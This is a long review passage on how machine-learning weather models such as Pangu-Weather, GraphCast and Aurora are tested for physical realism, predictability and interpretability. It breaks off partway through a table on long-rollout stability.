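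Another approach is to simulate extreme events with a physics-based model. In rare-event sampling, researchers run many simulations, repeatedly stop those that are not heading towards the chosen event, and make slightly altered copies of the rest. A fast learned model can predict which simulations are worth continuing, as in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025). The resulting extremes obey the physics-based model's equations, and developers can add them to a network's training data. In their cyclone study, Sun and colleagues prefer this to training on storms generated by another network, because nobody had yet shown that such networks produce physically realistic extremes beyond their own training data.

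In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from the outcome they wanted and used a weather model that can trace errors backwards to find a small change in the starting state that would produce it. Starting from Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic, they found a version that turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and reached a pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They obtained similar results for four other hurricanes. Because the changes to the starting state are small, anyone can run the same state through a finer physics-based model and see whether the storm still forms. That check matters because Hakim and Agrawal's model does not resolve the hurricane's core, and they do not know how much this affects the result.

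## Tests of physical behaviour in idealised cases and single storms

Researchers can also test a trained network without retraining it. They start it from an artificial state with one local disturbance whose evolution is well established from theory and decades of simulation, then check where the disturbance goes, how fast it travels and what it becomes.

The speed of the response is informative because a network, unlike the real atmosphere, could respond instantly on the other side of the world. Hakim and Masanam (2023) expected such an instant response when they began testing Pangu-Weather for *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*.

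### Four disturbances in Pangu-Weather

Hakim and Masanam used the average winter or summer atmosphere in ERA5 as a background. It is smoother than any state in the training data, and Pangu-Weather would normally start changing it at once. They therefore subtracted that change at every step:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + h

Here N is one step of the network, x̄ is the average atmosphere, and h is a constant heat source, used in only one of the tests. Without a disturbance or a heat source, the state stays at x̄ indefinitely, so any change in the forecast comes from what the researchers added.

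The first test warmed the tropical air around 120°E by 0.1 °C a day. Theory predicts that winds will converge along the equator and that a cyclonic swirl will form on each side of it, towards the western end of the heating. Pangu-Weather produced this pattern, known as the Matsuno–Gill response. It also produced a chain of highs and lows that spread gradually towards the poles and was stronger in the winter hemisphere, as in earlier studies.

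To simulate a mid-latitude storm, Hakim and Masanam placed a trough of low pressure about 5 km up, east of Japan. A surface cyclone formed east of the trough within two days, and by day four the two were almost vertically aligned, as in a mature storm. Smaller cyclones resembling polar lows developed behind the storm, where cold air crossed warmer water. With a summer background, the storm was much weaker and no polar lows appeared.

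Another test concerned geostrophic balance, in which the Coriolis force, an effect of the Earth's rotation, offsets the pull towards low pressure. Large-scale winds outside the tropics are close to this balance, so they blow nearly along lines of equal pressure. Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500 hPa surface by up to 100 m in one region without adding a matching wind, and ran the networks trained for steps of 1, 3 and 6 hours.

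| Time | Added wind | Depth of the low |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 100 m |
| 1 hour | About 5 m/s, towards the low | 89 m |
| 3 hours | About 10 m/s, turning clockwise | 74 m |
| 6 hours | Nearly along the height contours | 58 m |

This is the expected sequence, in which air starts moving towards the low, the Earth's rotation turns it, and the low partly fills as its energy goes into the wind. When the researchers put the same disturbance on the equator, where the Coriolis force vanishes, the wind turned much more slowly. Signals travelled east and west at about 20 m/s, a typical speed for tropical gravity waves.

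Finally, they placed weak lows of varying depth in the tropical Atlantic in summer. Lows shallower than about 5 hPa did not intensify, but deeper ones quickly became hurricanes and curved around the subtropical high. Stronger storms took more northerly tracks, as theory predicts. When they removed all the water vapour, a low that had become a hurricane in the earlier test decayed.

The heating and balance tests are the best evidence that Pangu-Weather learned more than the weather patterns in its training data, since ERA5 contains neither an artificial heat source nor a deep low without winds. ERA5 does contain many hurricanes and winter storms, so success in those tests is less surprising. The tests check the pattern of the model's response better than its size, because Hakim and Masanam compared the results with published work and did not run a physics-based model on the same disturbances.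 By day 20, for example, the weak tropical heating had changed the 500 hPa height by more than 100 m in places, and the study does not establish whether that is the right amount. The tests also do not cover events stronger than those in the training data, which FourCastNet could not forecast in the retraining experiment.

### Why tiny errors should grow fast

Researchers can also make a disturbance so small that it represents an error in the starting state. If errors always doubled in a fixed time τ, a forecast would stay useful for

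T = τ · log₂(E_max / E₀)

where E₀ is the starting error and E_max is the largest error a user will accept. Halving the starting error would always gain another τ, so better observations could extend forecasts without limit.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere does not work this way, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger scales. In a simple turbulence theory, each halving of the size shortens the time an error needs to spread to features twice as large by a factor of about 0.63. If the last and slowest stage takes 5 days, the total time is at most

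5 · (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 13.5 days

however small the first error was. This limit on forecasting is what researchers mean by the butterfly effect. Physics-based simulations put it at roughly two weeks, with the fastest early growth in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the fast early growth of very small starting errors. Taken at face value, this result would imply that the weather is predictable indefinitely. When they gave the model starting errors as large as those in real forecasts, the errors grew much as they do in physics-based models.

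Their 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, covered six models. Selz and Craig shrank ECMWF's estimated starting errors to 0.1% of their size and ran five forecasts with each model. They measured the spread by the difference kinetic energy,

DKE = variance of the west–east wind + variance of the south–north wind

across the five forecasts. In ICON, a German physics-based model run here on a 2.5 km grid, the DKE grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such burst.

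GraphCast, FourCastNet, NeuralGCM and GenCast showed some fast error growth, but it was unrelated to rain. Selz and Craig attribute it to numerical noise, probably from rounding on GPUs. On CPUs, the fast growth vanished in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM and weakened in GraphCast.

A further experiment varied the size of the starting errors and measured how long the spread between forecasts took to reach a quarter of its maximum. As the errors shrank, this time levelled off at 12 to 13 days in ICON, about 15 days in GraphCast and about 17 in NeuralGCM. It kept rising in Pangu-Weather and Aurora. The limits in GraphCast and NeuralGCM look plausible but come largely from noise, so learned models are a poor guide to how far ahead weather could be forecast in principle.

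The consequences for daily forecasting are much smaller. By one estimate that Selz and Craig cite, the fast small-scale growth dominates only once starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. They see no sign that its absence harms current forecasts. They name, but did not separately test, possible exceptions such as large thunderstorm complexes over North America and hurricanes that turn into mid-latitude storms, both of which can spoil forecasts far downstream.

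### Accuracy without the butterfly effect

Selz and Craig suspect that neural models fail to reproduce the growth of tiny errors because of their training data. Analyses contain errors far larger than 0.1% of current uncertainty, so a network trained on them can learn only how larger errors grow. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found the same deficiency in networks trained on a simple climate model, whose output contains no observation errors. They attribute it to coarse-graining, which removes small, fast features from the training data.

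One study trained neural networks on a version of the Lorenz-95 toy model in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Every network had the same design and training score, and only the data differed. Networks trained on just the slow variables at long intervals forecast them accurately but had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest interval had rapid error growth, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

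Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. A network trained on ERA5 stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Predicting backwards over many steps should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information, and tiny errors grow very quickly when a solver runs the equations in reverse. The network had evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, one in which errors grow slowly in both directions.

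If this explanation is right, the learned models are accurate partly because they lack the butterfly effect. They learn the average influence of small features on large ones without reproducing the errors that small features generate.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in the published versions of Pangu-Weather. The network with a 24-hour step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its errors grew slowly. The errors of the network with a 1-hour step grew rapidly, in a way that resembled the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. This evidence is weaker than that from the toy model. The 1-hour network feeds its output back 24 times as often, so its own errors have more chances to accumulate. It also generated more fine detail than ERA5 contains, and its early error growth did not reliably coincide with rain. The researchers decline to call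 this growth the real butterfly effect.

### Spread in probabilistic models

Probabilistic models generate ensemble spread from random numbers, so they need not rely on the growth of tiny errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* compares five-day ensembles from GenCast, FourCastNet 3, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's learned ensemble, with the physics-based ENS. All four reproduced the gradual shift of uncertainty towards larger features, and at wavelengths of 4,000 km and more their spread grew about as fast as that of ENS. At 400 km, three of them had realistic spread from the start, while NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the realistic amount and did not catch up.

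This comparison covers one starting date, and it does not test the response to tiny errors because its uncertainty is the size found in daily forecasting. Selz and Craig tested that response in GenCast by keeping the random numbers fixed and changing only the starting state, and GenCast failed like the other models.

The fine detail in these ensembles is also suspect. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a study led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon at South Korea's Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, examined a year of GenCast forecasts. Wind energy at the smallest scales increased as the forecasts went on, whereas in physics-based models it decreases. Below about 400 km, the rotating and diverging parts of the wind also became equally strong, as they would be in random noise, and the edges of the jet stream looked grainy. The team found a similar pattern in AIFS-ENS.

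Price and colleagues had reported that GenCast's spectra closely match ERA5's. Both findings can be true because a forecast can contain about the right amount of small-scale variation even if that variation doesn't resemble real weather. A user can therefore trust the ensemble's spread of highs and lows more than differences between ensemble members over distances of 200 km.

### Tracing a forecast back to its starting state

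Researchers can also choose an outcome and find which starting conditions influenced it most, rather than adding a disturbance and watching it develop. For an outcome K and a starting state x₀, they calculate the gradient ∂K/∂x₀, which measures how much K changes when each starting value changes slightly. Physics-based models need an adjoint for this, a specially written program that runs a simplified model in reverse, whereas neural networks need only the backpropagation already used to train them.

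Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, studied Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010. They used an SFNO network and the adjoint of a physics-based model to find which initial conditions affected the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. In both models, the wind energy was sensitive to a narrow filament of moisture stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. As the forecast period lengthened from 24 to 48 hours, the network's sensitive areas moved west, which makes sense because weather there travels east.

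Baño-Medina and colleagues also changed the starting state along these gradients. Adding moisture to the filament and sharpening the moisture and temperature contrasts strengthened the storm, and the opposite changes weakened it by almost as much. But the network's gradients were coarser than the adjoint's and included a signal high in the atmosphere with no known physical explanation, which the researchers think may be spurious. The comparison covers one storm and was made by eye, using models with different variables and starting data.

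Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used gradients to improve the starting state itself. They ran a 1° version of GraphCast, measured its error against the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting values to reduce it:

x₀ ← x₀ − η · ∂(error)/∂x₀

with η setting the size of each adjustment. They repeated this hundreds of times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The average squared error at ten days fell by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. In a smaller set, which they adjusted over 32 days, forecasts of the 500 hPa height stayed useful for 27.5 days.

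No one could have issued these forecasts in advance, because the method needs to know the later weather. Vonich and Hakim argue that the forecasts still show that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least a month, and that fast-growing errors in small features may affect large ones only weakly. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question.

The disagreement is about whether the adjustments corrected errors in ERA5 or compensated for flaws in GraphCast. If they corrected ERA5, the adjusted states should improve forecasts from any good model. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The difference is partly because Pangu-Weather can use only some of the adjusted information, but much of GraphCast's gain probably came from compensating for its flaws. The adjustments may also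 have corrected real errors in ERA5, since on average they strengthened the tropical overturning circulation, which appears too weak in ERA5 when compared with weather balloon measurements.

Adjustments over more than 14 days also required 64-bit arithmetic, because the changes to the starting state became too small for the usual 32 bits. No observing system comes close to that precision. The experiment therefore shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from a suitable starting state, but not that the weather can be forecast a month ahead. Vonich and Hakim suggest running the improved states through a physics-based model, which would be a stronger test.

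### Balance and vertical motion in real forecasts

A forecast can have a small error in every variable and still combine them in ways the laws of motion rule out. Geostrophic balance makes the wind proportional to the slope of a pressure surface:

V = (g/f) · ΔZ/Δx

where ΔZ is the difference in height over a distance Δx, g is gravity and f depends on latitude. Suppose the forecast height is alternately 1 m too high and 1 m too low from one grid point to the next. That would hardly affect an average score. But a 2 m difference over 28 km corresponds to a mid-latitude wind of about 7 m/s, and over 2.5 km to nearly 80 m/s. Noise too faint to see on a height map can thus ruin any quantity that depends on slopes.

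Vertical motion is such a quantity. Where winds converge near the ground the air must rise, so meteorologists can calculate

∂ω/∂p = −(∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y)

where u and v are the horizontal winds, p is pressure and ω is the rate at which the pressure of a moving parcel of air changes. Bonavita used this kind of calculation on Pangu-Weather, which does not forecast vertical motion itself. Its version of Hurricane Lee was shallower than those of the IFS and of the older model behind ERA5, and was noisy and unrealistic in structure.

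Hurricane winds follow a related balance that includes the centrifugal force. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet violated this balance near storm centres. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports similar departures from it in the wind fields of two learned models. Both models also tended to make the inner core too large, especially in strong storms. Avantika Gori, one of the researchers, warned that "windfields can look realistic while still violating key aspects of atmospheric physics".

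A finer grid does not by itself make a learned model's storms realistic. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, tested Bris on Poly, a summer windstorm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023. Bris is a learned model with a fine grid over northern Europe and a coarse one elsewhere. It missed the strongest winds near the storm's centre, broke important physical balances, and did worse than MEPS, a regional physics-based model. A Utrecht University thesis with almost the same title attributes the broken balances to fine-scale noise in the output, which creates false gradients.

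### Fronts and atmospheric rivers

Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2024), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, examined four learned models' forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which killed at least 16 people in western Europe in November 2023. All four placed the storm correctly relative to the jet stream that drove its growth and reproduced the overall shape of its warm and cold regions. But all underestimated the strongest winds, and none reproduced the sharp temperature contrast along the front that wrapped around the storm's centre.

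Learned models also timed the December 2022 cold front on the US High Plains well but blurred its edge. The temperature contrast across a front helps drive rising air and strong winds, so weakening it affects more than the temperature forecast.

Learned models do not always make fronts too weak. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* cites a study of two European storms in which they matched HRES on frontal structure. In another study, of winter storms along the US East Coast, learned models had errors up to 20 to 30% lower than physics-based models and captured the main streams of rising and sinking air 7 to 10 days ahead. These studies cover too few storms to establish how often the fronts are too weak.

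Atmospheric rivers offer larger samples. Forecasters measure these long plumes of water vapour by integrated vapour transport, the moisture in a column of air multiplied by the wind that carries it. Detection programs usually look for a long, narrow area where this value exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 250 units, the real plume reaches 260 and the forecast reaches 240, the program finds no river in the forecast, even though the error is only 8%.

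This helps explain why learned models can forecast the moisture accurately point by point and still do worse than HRES at detection, most clearly in the mid-latitudes and at short range. Along the US West Coast, HRES detected atmospheric rivers better than five learned models for the first four days of the forecast. Aurora had low errors on individual variables but was the worst at detection.

### Useful forecasts that are not consistent states

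One reply to these findings is that a forecast can be useful without being a possible state of the atmosphere. Forecasters already use the average of an ensemble, even though averaging blurs fronts and the resulting wind and rain usually do not balance exactly. Physical consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) find in *Assessing the physical realism* that learned forecasts do well in some stable large-scale weather patterns where physics-based models have long-standing biases, although they too recommend physical checks alongside average scores.

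The reply holds when the user needs a quantity that evaluators can score directly, such as tomorrow's temperature in a city or the position of a hurricane in three days. Thousands of past forecasts show how large the errors are, and violations of physical balance elsewhere in the map do not change those errors. The reply also holds for hybrid systems that take only the largest-scale features from a learned forecast and leave the fine detail to a physics-based model.

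Neural weather forecasts can fail when they are used to calculate other quantities. A storm-surge model needs the size and shape of a hurricane's wind field as well as its peak wind, so a forecast with too large an inner core can put the flooding in the wrong place. Forecasters who look for rising air or sharp fronts to anticipate severe storms face the same difficulty, because these features depend on gradients that average scores barely test.

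In research, whether a learned model can stand in for a physics-based one depends on the mechanism under study. Hakim and Masanam propose trying many ideas quickly in a learned model and running only the promising ones in a physics-based model. This approach suits questions about large waves, where Pangu-Weather behaved as theory predicts. It would mislead anyone studying the limits of predictability, because the right idea might fail in the learned model and never be tested in the physics-based one.

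## What is found inside the networks

Hakim and Masanam found that Pangu-Weather responds to an artificial heat source much as theory predicts, but their tests did not show how the network arrives at that response. A correct forecast doesn't show how the network made it either. Suppose nearly all the strong cyclones in the training data formed in late summer. A network could use the warm, moist air around a storm to forecast that it will strengthen, or it could rely partly on the date, which GraphCast receives as an input. Both methods would score well on late-summer storms, but the one that relies on the date might do worse when a storm forms in an unusual month.

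Researchers look inside the networks to find out what the models have learned. At worst, according to Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, the models only interpolate between situations in their training data. They might instead have learned to solve the known equations. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, raise the possibility that the models solve physical equations different from the known ones.

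Even the 1° version of GraphCast produces about 84 million internal numbers in one six-hour step, which makes them difficult to study. Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) built a program for browsing them, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*. The user picks a region, such as a trough of low pressure over North America, and the program finds the combination of numbers that varies most there. On a world map, the combination from that trough also formed a pair of opposite patches at other northern troughs. Another combination, from a region around the Sahel, followed humidity near the ground. Tempest and colleagues call these case studies preliminary, and anyone searching so many numbers by eye will find some matches by chance.

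### Reading known quantities out of Aurora

A linear probe is a more systematic method. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, chooses a property with known answers, such as whether a place is land, and fits a simple formula that predicts the property from the latent numbers h at that place:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here p is the estimated probability, w and b are the fitted values, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If the formula works on new cases, a weighted sum of the latent numbers can extract the property.

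Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, fitted probes to the encoder's output, which the network produces before it computes a forecast. They tested for land, extreme heat in Europe, and atmospheric instability. They measured instability with the K-index, which combines temperature and humidity at three heights to indicate the chance of thunderstorms. A probe's precision is the share of the places it marks that really have the property, and its recall is the share of places with the property that it marks.

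| Property | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Heat above the 75th percentile | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Heat above the 95th percentile | 89.8% | 88.4% |
| Heat above the 99th percentile | 89.2% | 79.5% |
| K-index threshold of 20 | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| K-index threshold of 35 | 93.6% | 92.1% |

The probe for the most extreme heat was 99% accurate overall but missed a fifth of the real cases. The overall accuracy means little because, judging by the other scores, only about 3% of the samples were that hot, so a probe that always answered "no" would have been about 97% accurate.

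These results are weaker evidence of learned physics than they appear. Aurora receives a land-sea map and near-surface temperature as inputs, so a successful probe for either shows only that the encoder kept the information. The K-index is more informative because Aurora does not receive it, though it can be quickly calculated from inputs that Aurora does receive. All the samples also come from two and a half days in July 2024, so they contain very few independent weather situations.

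The probe's weakness on extreme heat resembles that of Aurora's forecasts, which missed most of the heat records of 2022 but raised relatively few false alarms. The probe cannot show that the two are connected, because it may have missed cases for lack of training examples, and the rest of the network might still recover what the probe could not extract. Richards and Balan also treat the wide gap between the probe's scores for land and sea as a sign that Aurora relies heavily on the distinction between them. But the scores describe only the probe, and testing what Aurora relies on would require changing the latent numbers and rerunning the model.

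Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, looked for the main patterns inside a small version of Aurora without first choosing a property to look for. Over the United States in 2005, the largest pattern separated winter from summer and accounted for 24% of the variation. The 17 stormy days did not form a separate group from the 30 calm ones. The method may explain this, because it summarised the whole country in a few statistics, and a storm changes only part of the map while a season changes all of it.

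Researchers traced Aurora's internal representation of the Great Storm of 1987 back to its inputs. The most influential points lay along the storm's fronts and around its centre. Masking the top 1% of points changed the pressure forecast 3.3 times as much as masking random points. This compares the altered forecast with the original, so it measures the points' influence on the forecast, not their effect on its accuracy. Points inside a storm, however chosen, would probably matter more than random points over the North Atlantic.

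### Splitting GraphCast's activations into features

Probes can find only what the researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders start from the network's activations, the values it computes for a given input, and look for recurring patterns in them. Single activations are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated things. An autoencoder rewrites the 512 numbers at a mesh node as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

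v ≈ b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆

Each w is a fixed list of 512 numbers, called a feature, and α is how strongly that feature is active at the node. In the main version used on GraphCast, at most 32 of the 4,096 strengths can be nonzero. Training adjusts the dictionary to reproduce the activations as closely as possible but doesn't label the features, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one means.

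MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained autoencoders on GraphCast's activations halfway through its 16 processing rounds, using ERA5 weather from 1979 to 2019. Some features were active over rainforests in daylight, and others followed the tropical rain belt. Two followed the yearly growth and retreat of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic, although GraphCast has no variable for sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the match with sea ice is only a correlation. A network could get much of the same information from air temperature and the time of year.

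They then compared the features with hand-labelled maps of extreme weather, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Feature 3243 matched tropical cyclones with an F1 of 0.48. If its precision and recall were equal, it would find about half of the cyclone area, and about half of the area it marked would be cyclone. That is a good result because cyclones cover only about one node in 10,000, and the best single activation scored only 0.01. For atmospheric rivers, a single activation reached 0.30, probably because the rivers coincide closely with moist air. No feature matched atmospheric blocking, in which a stalled high diverts the usual westerly flow; the best score was 0.1.

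As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the procedure on an untrained copy of GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and seasonal rhythms. These come from the weather data and would appear in almost any network, so they are poor evidence of learning. MacMillan and Ouellette also compared the strongest features by eye. Those of the untrained copy mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those of the trained network looked more like weather.

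### Changing a feature and rerunning the forecast

A feature can match cyclones without affecting the forecast. To test whether feature 3243 has an effect, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its strength by 1 + γ at every step of a ten-day forecast and changed nothing else. In forecasts of Hurricane Ida (2021), the storm became consistently stronger as γ increased from −0.5 to 0.5. The largest increase produced a runaway, unphysical storm. With the other values, Ida roughly kept its path and decayed over land. Other cyclones responded similarly.

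The wind and pressure also changed together. For moderate values of γ, the winds around the eye agreed with those calculated from the slope of the pressure surfaces under the same balance that FourCastNet violated near storm centres. This is better evidence than a match with labelled maps, because it shows that the feature influences the storm. But MacMillan and Ouellette note that later layers may repair a disturbed state. In that case, the balance would come from the rest of the network and would be weak evidence about the feature.

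In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (November 2026), Gu and Last used the same autoencoder to change GraphCast's forecasts of seven rapidly intensifying cyclones. They chose one feature associated with rising air, which they label convection, and one associated with low-level rotation, or vorticity. Resetting the convection feature to its normal level on storm-free days reduced the storms' deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa, and doing the same to the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. Resetting comparison features reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa, but this was a weak test because those features were barely active inside the storms, so resetting them changed little.

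GraphCast usually makes such storms too weak, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the features. With the best strength for each storm, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51% for convection and 42% for vorticity. A forecaster could not choose the strength that way without knowing how the storm developed, so Gu and Last repeated the test, using for each storm the strength that had worked best on the other six. The table gives the median pressure error in hPa.

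| Forecast | Strength chosen in hindsight | Strength chosen from the other six storms |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast unchanged | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Convection feature amplified | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Simple statistical correction | – | 2.3 |

The convection feature then made the forecasts worse than leaving GraphCast alone. The amplification strength that worked for Hurricane Ida quadrupled the error for Typhoon Haiyan. Amplifying the vorticity feature still helped, but correcting each forecast by the average error of the other six storms did slightly better. Gu and Last argue that amplification still has an advantage because it changes the whole forecast storm, not only its pressure. They scored the forecasts against ERA5, in which the central pressures of these seven storms are more than 40 hPa too high, so a better score means a closer match to storms that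 are far too weak. Three of the seven storms are also from years in GraphCast's training data.

### A feature tied to the mesh

MacMillan and Ouellette noticed that some features follow GraphCast's computational mesh rather than the weather. They suggest that the network may need to treat nodes differently because some have long-range connections and others do not. To test whether such features matter, Gu and Last shifted the weather in the input east or west by 45° to 270° and checked which features stayed on the same nodes. Six did at every angle.

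They then set one of the six to zero throughout two-day forecasts from six dates in 2020. The global error in the height of the 500 hPa surface rose by 1.50 m, or 19%. Removing another feature with similar coverage, whose pattern followed the land, made almost no difference. GraphCast's accuracy therefore depends partly on a feature that does not correspond to anything in the atmosphere. Many other features of this kind, especially those covering fewer nodes, had smaller effects.

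A dependence on the mesh is not necessarily a fault. Physics-based models also contain quantities that exist only because of their grids, and the mesh will be the same in a warmer climate. But the result does undermine the argument that a network is trustworthy if its recognisable features make physical sense, because those features may be only part of what produces the forecast. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Gu and Last matched the two features on coverage and connections, but the mesh feature may have been stronger, and removing a stronger feature would disturb the later layers more.

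### Features that change from one autoencoder to the next

Both studies of GraphCast rely on a single autoencoder, and a second one trained on the same activations may produce a different dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this by training 96 autoencoders on activations from GPT-2, a language model, changing only the random starting values. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about three-quarters of the others. Many features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing these unstable features did little damage. As a group, they covered much the same part of the latent space in each run, so the autoencoders were partly describing the same information with different axes.

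Liu, Li and colleagues (October 2026) carried out a similar check on GraphCast in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*. They trained five autoencoders on the same layer and compared the features with the position, intensity and pressure pattern of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. The best feature for position had a median F1 of 0.51 in one autoencoder and 0.35 in another. Every autoencoder had several features related to position, some of which also matched the pressure pattern. Intensity was spread across far more features than position, about 700 compared with about 18 in the main autoencoder, by a measure of how many features share a relation.

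"The cyclone feature" therefore refers to the strongest of several features in one dictionary. The overall arrangement was more stable than any single feature, since it recurred in all five autoencoders and at all 16 layers. The arrangement may partly reflect the storms themselves, because a cyclone's position and its low pressure coincide. Liu and colleagues also stress that a match does not show whether GraphCast uses the feature.

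The features a search finds can also depend on the autoencoder's design. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, compared a standard autoencoder with one that learns a separate response curve for each feature, using SONNY, a small weather model with a 1.5° grid. Both found a feature for Typhoon Mangkhut. The second also had a feature centred on western Europe that peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record heatwave, but the standard autoencoder's closest match was 51° away, over the Middle East. The comparison used only one autoencoder of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference. Even so, a failed search, such as the one for blocking in GraphCast, is weak evidence that the network does not represent the phenomenon.

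### Large scales first, small ones later

Liu and colleagues also found that, in the first seven layers, the feature that best marked a cyclone's present position matched that position at least as well as the position six hours later, and usually better. From the eighth layer on, it matched the later position better. Beylich and colleagues followed the whole forecast through the layers with a method they call intermediate decoding.

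They applied each network's own decoder, normally used only on the final latent state, to the state after every layer. The latent numbers change their roles from layer to layer, so they first fitted a translator for each layer:

final state ≈ W · (state after layer i) + b

The translator uses the same W and b everywhere on Earth. The decoder then produces the forecast that the network could have made if it had stopped at that layer. The study covers GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, the single-forecast counterpart of ArchesWeatherGen.

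The forecast improved with nearly every layer in all three models, but much of the skill was present before the first layer. With only the encoder and decoder, GraphCast's mean squared error for most variables was already 30 to 70% of the error of a forecast that assumes no change. The mesh nodes have not exchanged any information at that stage, but the encoder receives two successive weather states, the location and the time of day. These inputs are evidently enough to predict how large waves move and how the ground warms after sunrise.

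The early layers mainly changed large features, and the later ones added smaller corrections. In GraphCast, the average wavenumber of the changes to the 500 hPa height rose from 13 to 71, which corresponds to wavelengths of roughly 3,000 km and 560 km. It rose from 12 to 25 in ArchesWeather and from 27 to 107 in Aurora, though Aurora returned to larger features on its coarsest internal grid. In GraphCast and Aurora, large-scale winds were close to geostrophic balance from the start, and smaller features became more balanced as processing went on. So the layers first produce a rough version of the whole six-hour change (24 hours in ArchesWeather) and then refine it, rather than stepping through the period in order as a physics-based model does.

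Beylich and colleagues attribute this order, with large scales corrected first, to the training score, since most of the atmosphere's variation is at large scales and correcting them first reduces the error most. Part of the order may come from the method, because the researchers fitted the translators by squared error, which tends to smooth out uncertain detail. The method would also miss anything a layer represents in a form no linear translator can convert. Still, the three models agree despite their different designs, which is good evidence that they build forecasts in a similar way.

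### What inspection adds to a validation

Inspecting a network can reveal dependencies that don't show up in forecast scores, such as GraphCast's need for a feature attached to its mesh. Autoencoders are suited to finding such dependencies because researchers don't have to name the quantity in advance. A probe may work as well for checking whether a network represents a known quantity. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that autoencoder features do not consistently beat simple linear methods at that task.

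Examining a network's internals can test whether it has learned relations that it was not explicitly taught. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) does this for the version of Aurora that forecasts air pollution. Its autoencoders, called AuroraScope, are available for others to use.

These findings do not establish how a network will behave in conditions unlike those in its training data. GraphCast's cyclone feature responds to storms like those it was trained on, and the experiments with Ida altered a storm of the same kind. The experiments do not show whether the feature would keep strengthening in a storm beyond the training range, and the runaway storm at the highest setting is not encouraging.

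The retrained FourCastNet models could be used to test whether inspecting a network can reveal failures that average scores miss. If researchers could distinguish the copies trained with major cyclones from those trained without them by examining their latent states in ordinary weather, inspection would have predicted such a failure. The studies of GraphCast, Aurora and SONNY examined normally trained networks, so they did not make this comparison.

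## Simulating the climate of recent decades

A climate emulator with a six-hour step takes its own output as input about 1,460 times per simulated year. Many networks fail long before simulating enough weather to compare with decades of records.

### Why long rollouts drift or blow up

The effect of a small error depends on whether the network amplifies it. An error pattern that grew by 1% at every six-hour step would be only 1.5 times its original size after ten days, but about two million times after a year. If it shrank by 1% per step instead, it would die out. Ten-day forecast scores would barely differ between the two cases.

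Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues ran eight models for two years beyond their training data (*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, 2026). They recorded when any variable began to grow exponentially, which they call blow-up, and when the seasons disappeared.

| Model | First variable blows up | Near-surface temperature loses its seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, SFNO, DLESyM | not within two years | not within two years |
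| Pangu-Weather | not within two years | day 126 |
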